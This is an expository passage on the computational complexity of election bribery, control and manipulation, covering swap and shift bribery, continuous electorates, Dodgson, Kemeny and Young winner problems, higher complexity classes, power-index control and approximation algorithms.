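The hard part of the briber's problem is choosing the new rankings. Once they are chosen, the cheapest way to reach them is easy to compute. The briber has to swap each pair of candidates that the old and new rankings order differently, but only once, and needs no other swaps.

The cheapest plan may include swaps that do not involve p. Suppose a voter ranks u over w over p and gives a point to each of the top two. Swapping w and p costs 5, swapping u and w costs 1, and swapping u and p is free. If the briber swaps u and w first, p is then next to u and can move past it for free, so p gets a point for a total price of 1 instead of 5.

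In shift bribery, the briber can only pay a voter to move the preferred candidate p up by some number of places, so the order of the other candidates stays the same. Elkind and colleagues liken this to a campaign that promotes its own candidate without discussing how the others compare with each other.

| Rule | Shift bribery | Swap bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | Easy | Easy |
| k-approval, for a fixed k of 2 or more | Easy | NP-complete |
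| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Copeland, maximin | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top k candidates. In shift bribery, the only useful bribe is to raise the preferred candidate p to place k, so each voter effectively has one price. Swap bribery also lets the briber choose which rivals lose points. If k is part of the input, swap bribery is NP-complete even with one voter.

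The proof for Borda shift bribery uses the exact cover problem from the previous section, which asks whether k triples from a list can contain each of 3k elements exactly once. The candidates are p and the elements, and the budget is k. For each triple, one voter ranks its three elements first, then p, then everyone else, and charges 1 to move p up by one, two or three places. Other voters cost more than k to bribe and give every element a lead of 3k + 1 points over p.

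Moving p to the top of a cheap ballot gives p three points and takes one point from each element in the triple. With k such bribes, p gains at most 3k points, so p ties with every element only if each of them loses a point. The k triples must therefore cover all 3k elements without overlapping. The numbers in this proof are small, so the proof still works if they are written in unary.

Swap bribery is also at least as hard as the possible winner problem, which is the problem of deciding whether p can win under some completion of ballots that leave certain pairs of candidates unranked. The reduction completes these ballots arbitrarily, then sets the price of swapping an unranked pair to 0 and the price of any other swap to 1. With a budget of 0, the briber can produce exactly the permitted completions. Manipulation is the special case of the possible winner problem in which some ballots are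 blank and the rest are complete.

Faliszewski and colleagues showed that bribery under approval voting becomes easy when the briber pays for each changed approval instead of each changed ballot. The briber can buy approvals for the preferred candidate p, and then separately pay voters to withdraw approval from each rival who is still ahead. In a ranking, by contrast, no candidate can move up without another moving down. Elkind and colleagues conclude that bribery was easy in earlier models with detailed prices because the ballots were more flexible, not because of the prices themselves.

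With a fixed number of candidates, swap bribery is easy for every anonymous rule whose winners are easy to compute. This is because only polynomially many collections of ballots are possible, and a standard matching algorithm finds the cheapest way to reach each one.

### Listing voters by number

That enumeration takes polynomial time when the input lists every ballot. A succinct, or high-multiplicity, input gives only the number of voters for each distinct ranking. It can be exponentially shorter, so the enumeration may no longer take time polynomial in the input's length.

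This input can contain numbers as large as those in a weighted election, but the attacker can divide a group of a billion voters almost anywhere. With few candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues use this freedom to write unweighted bribery under a scoring rule as an integer program, a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. For three candidates, there are 36 unknowns, one for the number of voters who move from each of the six rankings to each of the six, including those who stay where they are. The inequalities require that:

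- no number is negative, and the numbers for each original ranking add up to its voters;
- at most k voters change their ranking;
- p ends up with at least as many points as each rival.

The numbers of unknowns and inequalities do not depend on the size of the electorate. In 1983, Hendrik Lenstra found a polynomial-time algorithm for integer programs with a fixed number of unknowns, so bribery remains easy here. Faliszewski and colleagues note that the algorithm is unattractive in practice because its running time has a very large constant factor.

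Zack Fitzsimmons and Edith Hemaspaandra studied this kind of input more broadly in a 2019 article on high-multiplicity election problems. They found that easy problems generally stay easy, although they often had to adapt the algorithm or find a new one. Adding weights, by contrast, usually makes the problems harder.

### An electorate that can be divided anywhere

In a high-multiplicity election, an attacker still has to move a whole number of voters. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, August 2026) removes this restriction by treating the electorate as a continuous mass made up of a finite number of types. Voters of the same type have the same ranking and the same prices, and an attacker may move any fraction of a type to a new ranking.

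The Partition instance then becomes easy. If the five voters are blocks of mass 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2, with a price of 1 per unit of mass, the briber can buy the first two blocks and half of the third. This costs 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 and ties p with c. Every list of numbers now gives a yes-instance. For example, the list 4, 4, 4 has no split into two parts with equal sums, but the briber can buy one and a half blocks.

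If prices per unit of mass differ, a briber in a two-candidate election buys the cheapest mass first, and buys only part of the last block if the money runs out. With more candidates, the briber uses linear programming instead. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, like an integer program, but its unknowns may be fractions. Polynomial-time algorithms solve linear programs even when the number of unknowns is not fixed.

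Control by deleting voters under Borda gives a small example. Take the nine-voter election and add a tenth voter who ranks c over b over a. Now b has 13 points, c has 9 and a has 8, and the chair wants a to win. Let x, y and z be the amounts of each type that the chair deletes:

| Ranking | Mass | Amount deleted |
|---|---|---|
| a over b over c | 4 | x |
| b over c over a | 3 | y |
| c over b over a | 3 | z |

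The chair has to minimise x + y + z, with none of the three below 0 or above the mass of its type, subject to

2y + z − x ≥ 5 and y + 2z − 2x ≥ 1.

These inequalities hold when a catches up with both b and c. The best solution is y = 2.5, with x and z equal to 0. A chair who can delete only whole voters must delete three. But with twice as many voters of each type, deleting five of the 20 would be enough, the same share as 2.5 of 10. The continuous model describes the limit as the electorate grows in this way.

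Deletion problems have one unknown per type, so the program is short. The same approach works for shift bribery, where p can move to at most m places on each ballot, and for Bucklin, with a separate program for each level of the ballot at which the count might stop. For Bucklin, Koutecký and colleagues had to let exactly half the votes count as a majority, because otherwise a cheapest attack might not exist. If p had exactly half the first places, any additional share, however small, would give p a majority, so the briber could always find a smaller one.

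| Attack | Individual voters | Continuous electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting voters, Borda and Bucklin | NP-hard | Easy |
| Bribery with prices, scoring rules in general | NP-hard | Easy |
| Shift bribery, Borda | NP-hard | Easy |
| Swap bribery, Borda, every swap costs 1 | NP-complete | Easy |
| Swap bribery, Borda, one price per swap for each type | NP-complete | Open |
| Swap bribery, Borda, any prices | NP-complete | NP-hard |

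All of these problems allow any number of candidates, which is why priced bribery of individual voters under scoring rules is hard here but easy in the earlier table.

When every swap costs 1, Borda swap bribery reduces to shift bribery. If the briber pays for five swaps on a ballot, moving p up five places instead, or to the top if that is nearer, costs no more and leaves p at least as well placed against every rival. The reduction also holds for individual voters, but shift bribery is then NP-hard.

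Ordinary priced bribery leads to a much longer program, because a bribed voter may adopt any of the m! rankings. An algorithm can solve the program without writing it all out if it can quickly find the most valuable ranking, given the value of p gaining a point on each rival. Koutecký and colleagues call this the pricing problem. Under a scoring rule, one such ranking puts p first and the other candidates in increasing order of value, so that the rival p most needs to catch comes last. With 20 types of voter and ten candidates, the resulting attack uses at most 29 combinations of a type and a new ranking, including those for voters who keep their old ranking.

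With arbitrary swap prices, the pricing problem is itself NP-hard under Borda, because it can encode a scheduling problem. In that problem, one machine processes jobs of equal length, some jobs must come before others, and delaying some jobs matters more than delaying others. Each rival stands for a job. Swaps that would put two jobs in a forbidden order, or move p from last place, cost too much, and all others are free. Finding the best ranking then means finding the best schedule. Splitting the electorate doesn't make the problem easier, because the difficulty is in ordering the candidates on a single ballot.

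Koutecký and colleagues still had to show that bribery itself is hard, because another algorithm might avoid the pricing problem. They proved that a fast algorithm for bribery could be used to solve the pricing problem too. One can run the bribery algorithm repeatedly, slightly changing the total mass or the margin by which p must beat a rival, and use the changes in cost to calculate the values needed to solve the pricing problem. Borda swap bribery is therefore hard even if only one type of voter accepts bribes.

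The open case in the table lies between these two results. In this case, all swaps within a type have the same price, but prices may differ between types. Koutecký and colleagues report that neither people nor AI systems have managed to find a fast algorithm for the corresponding pricing problem or prove it hard. Their method also does not handle Copeland's rule, because p can win by beating many different sets of rivals, and the number of linear programs needed to cover them all would grow exponentially.

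The continuous model suits a national campaign that deals with large groups of similar voters, where rounding to whole people makes little difference. It doesn't suit a shareholders' meeting where three investors each cast a third of the votes as a block, because a briber who can afford one and a half investors can buy only one.

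## Voting problems that gave complexity classes natural members

The study of elections has also benefited complexity theory, as Lane Hemaspaandra argues in a 2018 conference essay. Work on voting revived the Borodin–Demers theorem and one-to-one reductions, and it supplied natural complete problems for several classes that had few or none.

### Why theorists want complete problems

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Proving a problem complete settles its complexity, because nothing in the class is harder. NP has thousands of complete problems, but some classes may have none. Nobody knows a complete problem, even an artificial one, for NP ∩ coNP or for BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Some theorists nonetheless think BPP captures tractability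 better than P.

Other classes have complete problems, but only ones built to fit the class's definition. Theorists define a class to capture a kind of computation they consider important. If no problem posed for its own sake needs that kind of computation, one may wonder whether the class matters. Hemaspaandra compares defining such a class to hosting a party that nobody attends.

### Lewis Carroll's rule

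In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a voting rule for elections that may have no Condorcet winner. A candidate's score is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots needed to make them beat every rival head to head. The candidate with the lowest score wins.

The nine-voter election has a Condorcet winner, b, whose score is 0. But suppose the two c-voters rank a second instead of b:

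| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c |
| 3 | b over c over a |
| 2 | c over a over b |

Now a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. Candidate a needs one more vote against c and can get it with one swap on a c-voter's ballot. Candidate b needs two more votes against a, and c needs three more against b. Each of these votes also takes one swap. The scores of a, b and c are therefore 1, 2 and 3, and a wins.

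With many candidates, it is hard to choose the ballots on which a candidate should move up, because moving up on different ballots helps against different rivals. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989, by a reduction from exact cover, that deciding whether a candidate's score is at most k is NP-complete. They also proved that the winner problem is NP-hard, but left open whether it is in NP.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, answered this in 1997. They began with a new hardness proof for the score, based on three-way matching. The input is three lists of q elements each and n triples, each with one element from each list. The question is whether some q of the triples contain every element exactly once. The election has a candidate c, the 3q elements and two spare candidates:

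| Number of voters | Ranking, from the bottom up |
|---|---|
| 1 for each triple | A spare candidate, c, the three elements of the triple, the other spare candidate, everyone else |
| n − 1 | Everyone else, then c at the top |

Each element beats c by n votes to n − 1, so c needs one more vote against each of the 3q elements. Each swap gains c one vote against one candidate, so c's score is at least 3q. It is exactly 3q if c can move up three places on each of q ballots whose triples do not overlap. If there are no such triples, c can go to the top of one ballot, which takes 3q + 1 swaps because c must also pass a spare candidate. The score is therefore always 3q or 3q + 1, which made the next step possible.

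### Asking all the questions at once

A list of swaps is enough to prove that a candidate's score is low. Proving that the candidate has won also requires showing that no rival has a lower score, and there is no obvious short proof that no shorter list of swaps would work for any rival.

An algorithm with a SAT oracle can find the winner easily. For each candidate and each number k, it asks the oracle whether the candidate's score is at most k, then compares the scores. With ten candidates and 100 voters, no score exceeds 900, so about 9,000 queries are enough. No query depends on the answer to another, so the algorithm can submit them all together.

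The class Θ₂ᵖ, also called parallel access to NP, contains the problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve by asking an NP oracle all their questions at once. It includes NP and coNP and lies inside P^NP, where later questions may depend on earlier answers.

An equivalent definition lets questions depend on earlier answers but limits their number to roughly the logarithm of the input length. For example, 11 such questions can replace 1,000 simultaneous ones. The first ten find the number of yes answers by binary search, starting with whether there are at least 500. This is an NP question because 500 certificates, one for each yes answer, prove that there are. The last question is whether the original algorithm accepts when that many certified answers are yes and the rest are no.

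Θ₂ᵖ had appeared in several important theorems, but its standard complete problems were contrived. One of them, which Klaus Wagner studied in 1987, asks whether a list of formulas contains an odd number of satisfiable ones. Wagner also showed that a problem is hard for Θ₂ᵖ if this kind of odd-or-even question can be encoded in it for lists in which all the yes-instances come first.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues used Dodgson scores to do this. Here are three lists of four matching instances, with q = 2 throughout, so each score is 6 for yes and 7 for no:

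| Instances | Scores | First plus third | Second plus fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, no, no | 6, 7, 7, 7 | 13 | 14 |
| Yes, yes, no, no | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 6, 6, 6, 7 | 12 | 13 |

The first total is lower exactly when the number of yes-instances is odd. The proof combines several elections into one so that their scores add up, then merges the two resulting elections so that the candidates with these totals compete for first place. If the construction adds one to the first total, the candidate with that total ties for first when the number of yes-instances is odd and loses when it is even.

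The winner problem for Dodgson's rule is complete for Θ₂ᵖ. It can be in NP only if NP equals coNP, because Θ₂ᵖ contains coNP.

Hemaspaandra's essay overstates the case in saying that the class had no natural complete problem before this result. Gottlob (1995), in *NP Trees and Carnap's Modal Logic*, had already proved that testing whether a formula is valid in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's modal logic is complete for the same class. The paper also covers a problem about which beliefs follow from a logical theory. Eiter and Gottlob (1997), in *The Complexity Class Theta2p*, surveyed further applications in logic and artificial intelligence. The Dodgson paper makes the more careful claim that "essentially all" the earlier complete problems were somewhat convoluted and that its own was the most natural one known.

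More examples soon followed. *Raising NP Lower Bounds to Parallel NP Lower Bounds*, by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, describes a year in which theorists proved Θ₂ᵖ-hardness for several old problems previously known only to be NP-hard or coNP-hard. One was finding a shorter formula equivalent to a given one.

### Kemeny and Young

Two other well-known rules have winner problems that are complete for Θ₂ᵖ. Young's rule counts how many voters would have to be deleted for a candidate to beat or tie every rival. Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement for each voter and each pair of candidates in the opposite order. The candidate at the top of that ranking wins. In the election above, all three rules choose a:

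| Rule | What it counts | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson | Swaps needed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Young | Deletions needed | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Kemeny | Disagreements with the best ranking that puts the candidate first | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel proved the result for Young elections in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (2003), and Edith Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved it for Kemeny elections in 2005. Koutecký and colleagues note that in a continuous electorate, Dodgson's and Young's winner problems become easy, but Kemeny's stays hard.

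Winners can be easy to find even when scores are hard to compute. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) considers voters who divide the candidates into only two groups, liked and disliked. The candidate liked by the most voters then beats or ties every other candidate head-to-head, so Young winners are easy to find. Computing a losing candidate's Young score is still NP-hard.

### "Exists" and "for all"

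Attack problems fall into higher complexity classes when someone can respond to the attacker. An ordinary attack problem is to decide whether some action succeeds. If an opponent moves next, that action must succeed against every possible reply.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The formula (x or y) and (not x or not y) is true when x and y have different values. For every y, there exists an x that makes it true, namely the opposite of y. But no single x makes it true for all y, because y can then be chosen to equal x.

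Theorists classify problems by how often such a question alternates between "exists" and "for all":

| Class | Form of the question | Example from elections |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Exists | The chair looks for a successful action |
| coNP | For all | The chair asks whether p wins however the manipulators vote |
| NP^NP | Exists, for all | The chair acts, then hostile manipulators vote |
| coNP^NP | For all, exists | Hostile manipulators vote, then the chair acts |
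| coNP^(NP^NP) | For all, exists, for all | The manipulators vote, the chair splits the electorate, and the manipulators vote again in the final |
| PSPACE | Any number of alternations | Allies and opponents vote in turn |

The examples assume that the winner is easy to compute. The classes with a fixed number of alternations make up the polynomial hierarchy. All of them are contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that each extra alternation allows harder problems, but nobody has proved it.

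### Voting one at a time

In a roll-call vote, people vote in order and hear the earlier votes. *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) models the moment when a coalition member is about to vote. This voter knows all the votes so far and which of the remaining voters are allies, but not how the outsiders will vote. The coalition shares a ranking of the candidates, and the input names one candidate, d.

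The question is whether the voter can cast a ballot that, with the help of later allies, ensures a win for d or someone the coalition prefers to d, however the outsiders vote.

Suppose the coalition prefers a to b to c, the plurality scores so far are a 2, b 4 and c 4, and three allies and two outsiders have yet to vote. The coalition can guarantee that a or b wins by voting for b, who then has at least 7 points while c can reach only 6. It cannot guarantee that a wins, because its votes bring a only to 5 and the outsiders can bring b or c to 6. The same comparison solves the problem for plurality in general, with or without weights.

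That algorithm is for the co-winner model. In the unique-winner model, the weighted problem is coNP-hard even with two candidates. Suppose only outsiders with weights 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2 still have real influence, the candidates are tied, and the coalition would accept either of them as sole winner. The outsiders can thwart the coalition only by forcing a tie, so they must split their weights into two equal sums, which is the Partition problem.

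For any rule whose winners are easy to compute, online manipulation is in PSPACE, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues designed a rule for which it is PSPACE-complete. Under this rule, a candidate's name encodes a formula whose variables come in blocks, and each voter's ballot sets the values of one block. Every candidate wins if the formula is true, and none wins otherwise. When allies and outsiders alternate, the coalition must determine whether there exist values for the first block such that for all values of the second there exist values for the third, and so on, which is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. If at most k coalition members have yet to vote, the "there exist" and "for all" steps number at most 2k, so k = 1 gives NP^NP.

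The complexity is much lower for familiar rules. Online manipulation is easy for k-approval and veto without weights. With weights and three candidates, veto depends on what the coalition wants to guarantee:

| The coalition wants | Best play by one side | What remains to be decided | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to win | The outsiders all veto a | Can the coalition divide its vetoes between b and c so that neither overtakes a? | NP-complete |
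| a or b to win | The coalition vetoes c | Can the outsiders divide their vetoes between a and b so that c wins alone? | coNP-complete |
| a, b or c to win | None needed | Nothing | Always yes |

An algorithm can read the coalition's goal from the input, make one query to a SAT oracle, and keep or reverse the answer. The whole problem is complete for P^NP[1], the class of problems solvable with one such query. Hemaspaandra suggests in an essay that this may be the first natural complete problem for that class.

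With four or more candidates, the problem is complete for P^NP. Suppose the coalition prefers a to b to c to d and wants a or b to win. The coalition divides its vetoes between c and d, and the outsiders divide theirs between a and b. If all four candidates are tied beforehand and each side has a total weight of 12, the side that can divide its weight more evenly has the advantage. A coalition with weights 5, 5 and 2 can divide them no more evenly than 7–5, so either c or d loses only 5 points. Outsiders with weights 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2 can divide them 6–6, so a and b each lose 6 points and finish behind that candidate. An algorithm has to find the best division for each side, and finding each one takes a series of queries to an NP oracle.

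The problem does not become harder when the coalition does not know the order of the remaining voters, because a coalition that must succeed in every order only needs to prepare for the worst one, in which all its members vote before any outsider. Ballots that work in that order work in any order. The question therefore has only one "exists" (over the coalition's ballots) followed by one "for all" (over the outsiders' ballots), so the problem is in NP^NP.

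### A chair against hostile manipulators

*Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) combines control with manipulation. The chair wants candidate p to win, while the manipulators want to prevent it.

In one example, the rule is Borda and the candidates are p, a and b. The only registered voters are manipulators with weights 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2. Two unregistered voters each have weight 17; one ranks p over a over b, and the other ranks p over b over a. The chair may add only one of them.

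| Play | a | b | p | Does p win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulators divide 6–6 between "a over b over p" and "b over a over p"; the chair adds "p over a over b" | 35 | 18 | 34 | No |
| The manipulators divide 7–5 in favour of a; the chair adds "p over b over a" | 19 | 34 | 34 | Yes, tied |
| The chair adds "p over a over b"; the manipulators all vote "a over b over p" | 41 | 12 | 34 | No |

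If the manipulators vote first, they can stop p only by dividing their weight equally. If they divide it unequally, the chair adds the voter who puts the stronger rival last. This makes the problem coNP-hard, and it is also NP-hard. If the chair acts first, the problem is only NP-complete, because checking two replies is enough, one in which all the manipulators rank a first and one in which they all rank b first.

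Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved that the general problems can be as hard as their forms suggest. For adding candidates, for example, the chair-first version is NP^NP-complete under one rule whose winners are easy to compute, and the manipulators-first version is coNP^NP-complete under another such rule. The highest class arises in partition of voters with ties promoting, when the manipulators vote first and may change their ballots for the final. If ties eliminate, at most two candidates reach the final, and an algorithm can check every way the manipulators might divide between them, so the last "for all" adds no difficulty.

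Deleting voters is an exception, because when the chair acts first, the problem is the union of an NP problem and a coNP problem, although early versions of the paper placed it at NP^NP. The chair gains nothing by deleting a sincere voter while a manipulator remains, because the manipulator could copy the deleted ballot. So the chair need only consider deleting manipulators alone, which leaves a "for all" question, or deleting all the manipulators and then some sincere voters, which leaves an "exists" question.

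For plurality, Condorcet and approval voting, every standard control problem that is easy without manipulators stays easy with them, whoever moves first. Under weighted veto with three candidates, control by adding or deleting voters is also easy against manipulators, even though manipulation alone is NP-complete, because the manipulators only want to stop p from winning and so all veto p.

### When even the winner is hard to find

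A second "for all" can also come from the voting rule. If a chair controls an election under Kemeny's rule, a proposed action is hard to verify because it is hard to tell who wins afterwards. *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* gives Θ₂ᵖ-hardness results for several kinds of control under Dodgson, Kemeny and Young. Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems*, raised this to NP^NP-completeness for the following problems:

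| Rule | Control problem |
|---|---|
| Dodgson | Adding candidates, deleting candidates |
| Young | Adding voters, deleting voters |
| Kemeny | Adding candidates, deleting candidates from a restricted list |
| A variant of Kemeny | Adding voters |

They conjecture that every standard kind of control is NP^NP-complete under the three rules. None can be harder than NP^NP, because an NP machine with an NP oracle can guess the chair's action and use the oracle to check the winner.

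The hardness proofs had to start from another NP^NP-complete problem, and there were few simple ones. Fitzsimmons and colleagues therefore created some from vertex cover, a standard NP-complete graph problem. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. One of the new problems is to decide whether one can delete at most k vertices from a given list so that a special vertex v belongs to some smallest vertex cover.

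To prove this problem hard, they start with a formula and ask whether there are values for the x-variables such that no values for the y-variables satisfy it. The graph contains these parts:

- For each variable, two joined vertices stand for "true" and "false". Deleting one vertex of an x-pair fixes the value of x.
- For each clause, four vertices are all joined to one another. Three are also joined to the values that would satisfy the clause, and the fourth is joined to v.

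Suppose the deletions have fixed all the x-variables, and that there are n y-variables and m clauses. Every cover needs at least one vertex from each y-pair and three from each clause group, or n + 3m in total. A cover of this size exists only if some values of the y-variables satisfy the formula, and such a cover cannot contain v. If no values satisfy the formula, the smallest cover has one more vertex and can include v. So v belongs to a smallest cover exactly when the deletions have made the formula unsatisfiable.

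For Kemeny, further reductions replace the vertices with candidates. Fitzsimmons and colleagues present the graph problems as useful starting points for other NP^NP-hardness proofs.

### Counting coalitions

Some attacks are defined with "for most" instead of "for all". The class PP contains problems of deciding whether at least half of the possible certificates are valid, such as whether most assignments satisfy a formula. NP^PP adds an "exists" in front. Its standard complete problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most assignments to the rest satisfy it. Seinosuke Toda proved that an algorithm with a PP oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time, even though "most" may sound weaker than "all".

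According to Hemaspaandra's essay, natural complete problems for NP^PP first appeared in the late 1990s, in research on planning, where one problem is to decide whether some plan is likely enough to succeed. Mattei, Goldsmith and colleagues later placed many problems about bribing and manipulating tournaments with uncertain results in NP^PP, but did not prove them complete.

Completeness results came from weighted voting games, which model bodies such as shareholders' meetings. Each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. A player's Penrose–Banzhaf index is the share of coalitions of the other players that lose without the player but win with them. For a game with n players,

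index of p = (number of coalitions that p turns from losing to winning) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, give an example with weights 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and a quota of 8. Let p be one of the players with weight 2:

| Player removed | Coalitions that need p | Index of p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 32 | 1/4 |
| One of weight 3 | 3 of 16 | 3/16 |
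| Another of weight 2 | 4 of 16 | 1/4 |

In control by adding or deleting players, the attacker may add or delete up to k players to change or preserve player p's power index. Deciding whether the attacker can succeed means determining whether a suitable set of players exists, and checking a set requires counting coalitions to compare p's index before and after the change.

Kaczmarek and Rothe (*Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley–Shubik …*, 2024) proved that control by adding players is NP^PP-complete, whether the goal is to increase the index, decrease it, not increase it, not decrease it, or keep it the same. The result also holds for the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a player tips the balance when the players join in random order. Previously, researchers knew only that these problems were PP-hard and in NP^PP.

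The proof encodes a formula in the digits of the weights. Each variable has two players, one for "true" and one for "false". One digit of a player's weight identifies the variable, and others mark the clauses that the player's value satisfies. Extra players fill up the clause digits, so that a coalition has exactly the target weight only if it contains one player for each variable and satisfies every clause. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to one such coalition. The attacker can add only players for the first k variables, and adding them fixes those variables' values. The number of coalitions that need p then depends on how many assignments to the other variables satisfy the formula.

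Deleting players is harder to analyse because all the players are in the game from the start, so the construction has to account for the exact number of solutions before any deletion. The 2025 paper proves NP^PP-completeness for three goals: decreasing the Penrose–Banzhaf index, not increasing it, and maintaining it. The best earlier lower bounds were Θ₂ᵖ-hardness for decreasing the index and coNP-hardness for the other two goals.

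### How natural are these problems?

Dodgson's rule is Hemaspaandra's best example of a natural member, because nobody in 1876 could have designed it to fit a complexity class. Control problems under Dodgson's, Kemeny's and Young's rules are nearly as good, since the rules and the standard attacks all existed before anyone combined them, but two of the Kemeny results needed an adjusted rule or attack. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021), which studies a chair who wants a particular ranking to be the consensus, describes one of its own NP^NP-complete problems as "not the most natural".

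Complexity theorists defined the online and competitive attacks themselves, knowing that alternating moves lead to higher classes. The situations do occur, since legislatures vote by roll call. But the PSPACE result depends on a voting rule whose ballots encode truth values, so the complete problem is little more than a logical formula written as an election. Fitzsimmons and colleagues also call their constructions artificial.

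The veto results are better evidence, because the rule is familiar and weighted votes are common. With three candidates, though, the problem is complete for P^NP[1] only because the coalition's goal is part of the input. For any fixed goal, it is NP-complete, coNP-complete or trivial. The four-candidate result holds even when the goal is fixed as electing one of the coalition's two favourites.

Researchers first defined power indices for weighted voting games, then added control problems by analogy with elections. Kaczmarek and Rothe motivate the control problems with the European Union, where Poland might insist that Germany's power not grow when Ukraine joins, or Luxembourg might insist that its own power not shrink when Britain leaves. These are natural concerns, but the formal problem also lets an attacker choose up to k members to admit or expel, which is a less familiar situation.

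Contests between a chair and manipulators may still yield natural examples. Fitzsimmons and colleagues ask whether rules that are hard to manipulate or control, such as Llull, Copeland and Schulze, provide complete problems for the classes above NP.

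## What an NP-hardness result says about safety

The word "resistant" suggests more than an NP-hardness theorem proves, because the theorem concerns only the worst case. A real attacker deals with only one election, may accept overspending a little, and may face only a few candidates or a small committee. Faliszewski and colleagues defend using complexity to protect elections in their 2010 survey, but they call the reliance on worst cases "perhaps the greatest single worry".

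### One manipulator more than necessary

An NP-hardness result may give little protection against manipulation, as the Borda rule shows. A single manipulator can use the greedy algorithm of 1989. The complexity for coalitions was unknown until 2011, when researchers proved that manipulation is NP-hard even for two manipulators. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, counts this question among the last open problems in the area. But before the hardness proof, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had found a fast algorithm that needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum.

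In the algorithm, the manipulators vote one after another. Each puts p first and ranks the rivals from the lowest current score to the highest, so the strongest rival gets the fewest points. Suppose two sincere voters cast the ballots a > c > b > p and b > a > c > p.

| Ballots counted | a | b | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sincere ballots | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Plus a first greedy ballot, p > c > b > a | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
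| Plus a second, p > c > b > a | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Plus a third, p > a > b > c | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| The sincere ballots plus p > b > c > a and p > c > a > b | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The greedy coalition needs three members. Two could have produced a tie, which counts as a win in the co-winner model, but only if they had coordinated their ballots from the start.

If the greedy algorithm for Borda needs g manipulators, the minimum is either g or g − 1. Only deciding between these two numbers is NP-hard, and a party that can find one more supporter does not need to know which is right. Walsh and his co-authors later designed two other greedy algorithms for Borda. These are not guaranteed to come within one manipulator of the minimum, but they found the smallest possible coalition in the vast majority of the random elections tested.

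Plurality bribery with both weights and prices is also NP-complete, but Faliszewski and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that finds a successful bribery whose cost is as close to the minimum as the briber wishes.

### Which control problems allow approximation

An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and, whenever a successful attack exists, finds one whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest. Bui and colleagues determined which of the standard control problems have such an algorithm under plurality, Condorcet and approval voting. The table gives their results, leaving out the problems that are easy or impossible to begin with.

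| Rule | Control problem | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Constructive, adding or deleting voters | Grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals |
| Approval | Constructive, partition of voters | None |
| Condorcet | Constructive, adding, deleting or partition of voters | None |
| Plurality | Constructive, deleting candidates | The number of candidates |
| Plurality | Destructive, deleting candidates | None |
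| Plurality | Both goals, adding candidates | None |
| Plurality | Both goals, all partitions of candidates, and partition of voters with ties promoting | None |

"None" means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P equals NP. Bui and colleagues obtained matching results for weighted voters.

Under approval voting, control by adding voters can be approximated because it is a covering problem. A chair who wants p to be the sole winner should add only voters who approve of p. Each added voter covers the rivals they do not approve of, because p gains a vote on those rivals and no others. If a rival is d votes ahead of p, at least d + 1 of the added voters must cover that rival.

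Suppose nobody has registered yet, and the pool contains three voters who all approve of p. The first leaves out the rivals a, b and c, the second leaves out d, e and f, and the third leaves out b, c, e and f. Adding the first two voters is enough to make p win, because p has two votes and each rival has one. A chair who begins with the voter who leaves out the most rivals picks the third, and then needs both of the others too.

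This is the set cover problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element. Always taking the set with the most new elements uses at most roughly ln m times the minimum number of sets, where m is the number of elements. That factor is about 3 for 20 rivals and 7 for 1,000. Bui and colleagues used a similar guarantee for a more general covering problem that allows for weights and rivals who start with a lead. Set cover has no essentially better efficient approximation unless P equals NP, so voter control has none either. A factor of 3 can matter a great deal to a chair who could find 10 suitable voters but not 30.

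The guarantee for deleting candidates under plurality is weak, because it comes from an algorithm that deletes everyone except p. A better algorithm may be hard to find, because some voters rank a group of other candidates above p and help p only once the whole group is deleted. A chair who needs k of these voters must therefore find k groups whose combined membership is small. If a conjecture about finding such groups is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of candidates.

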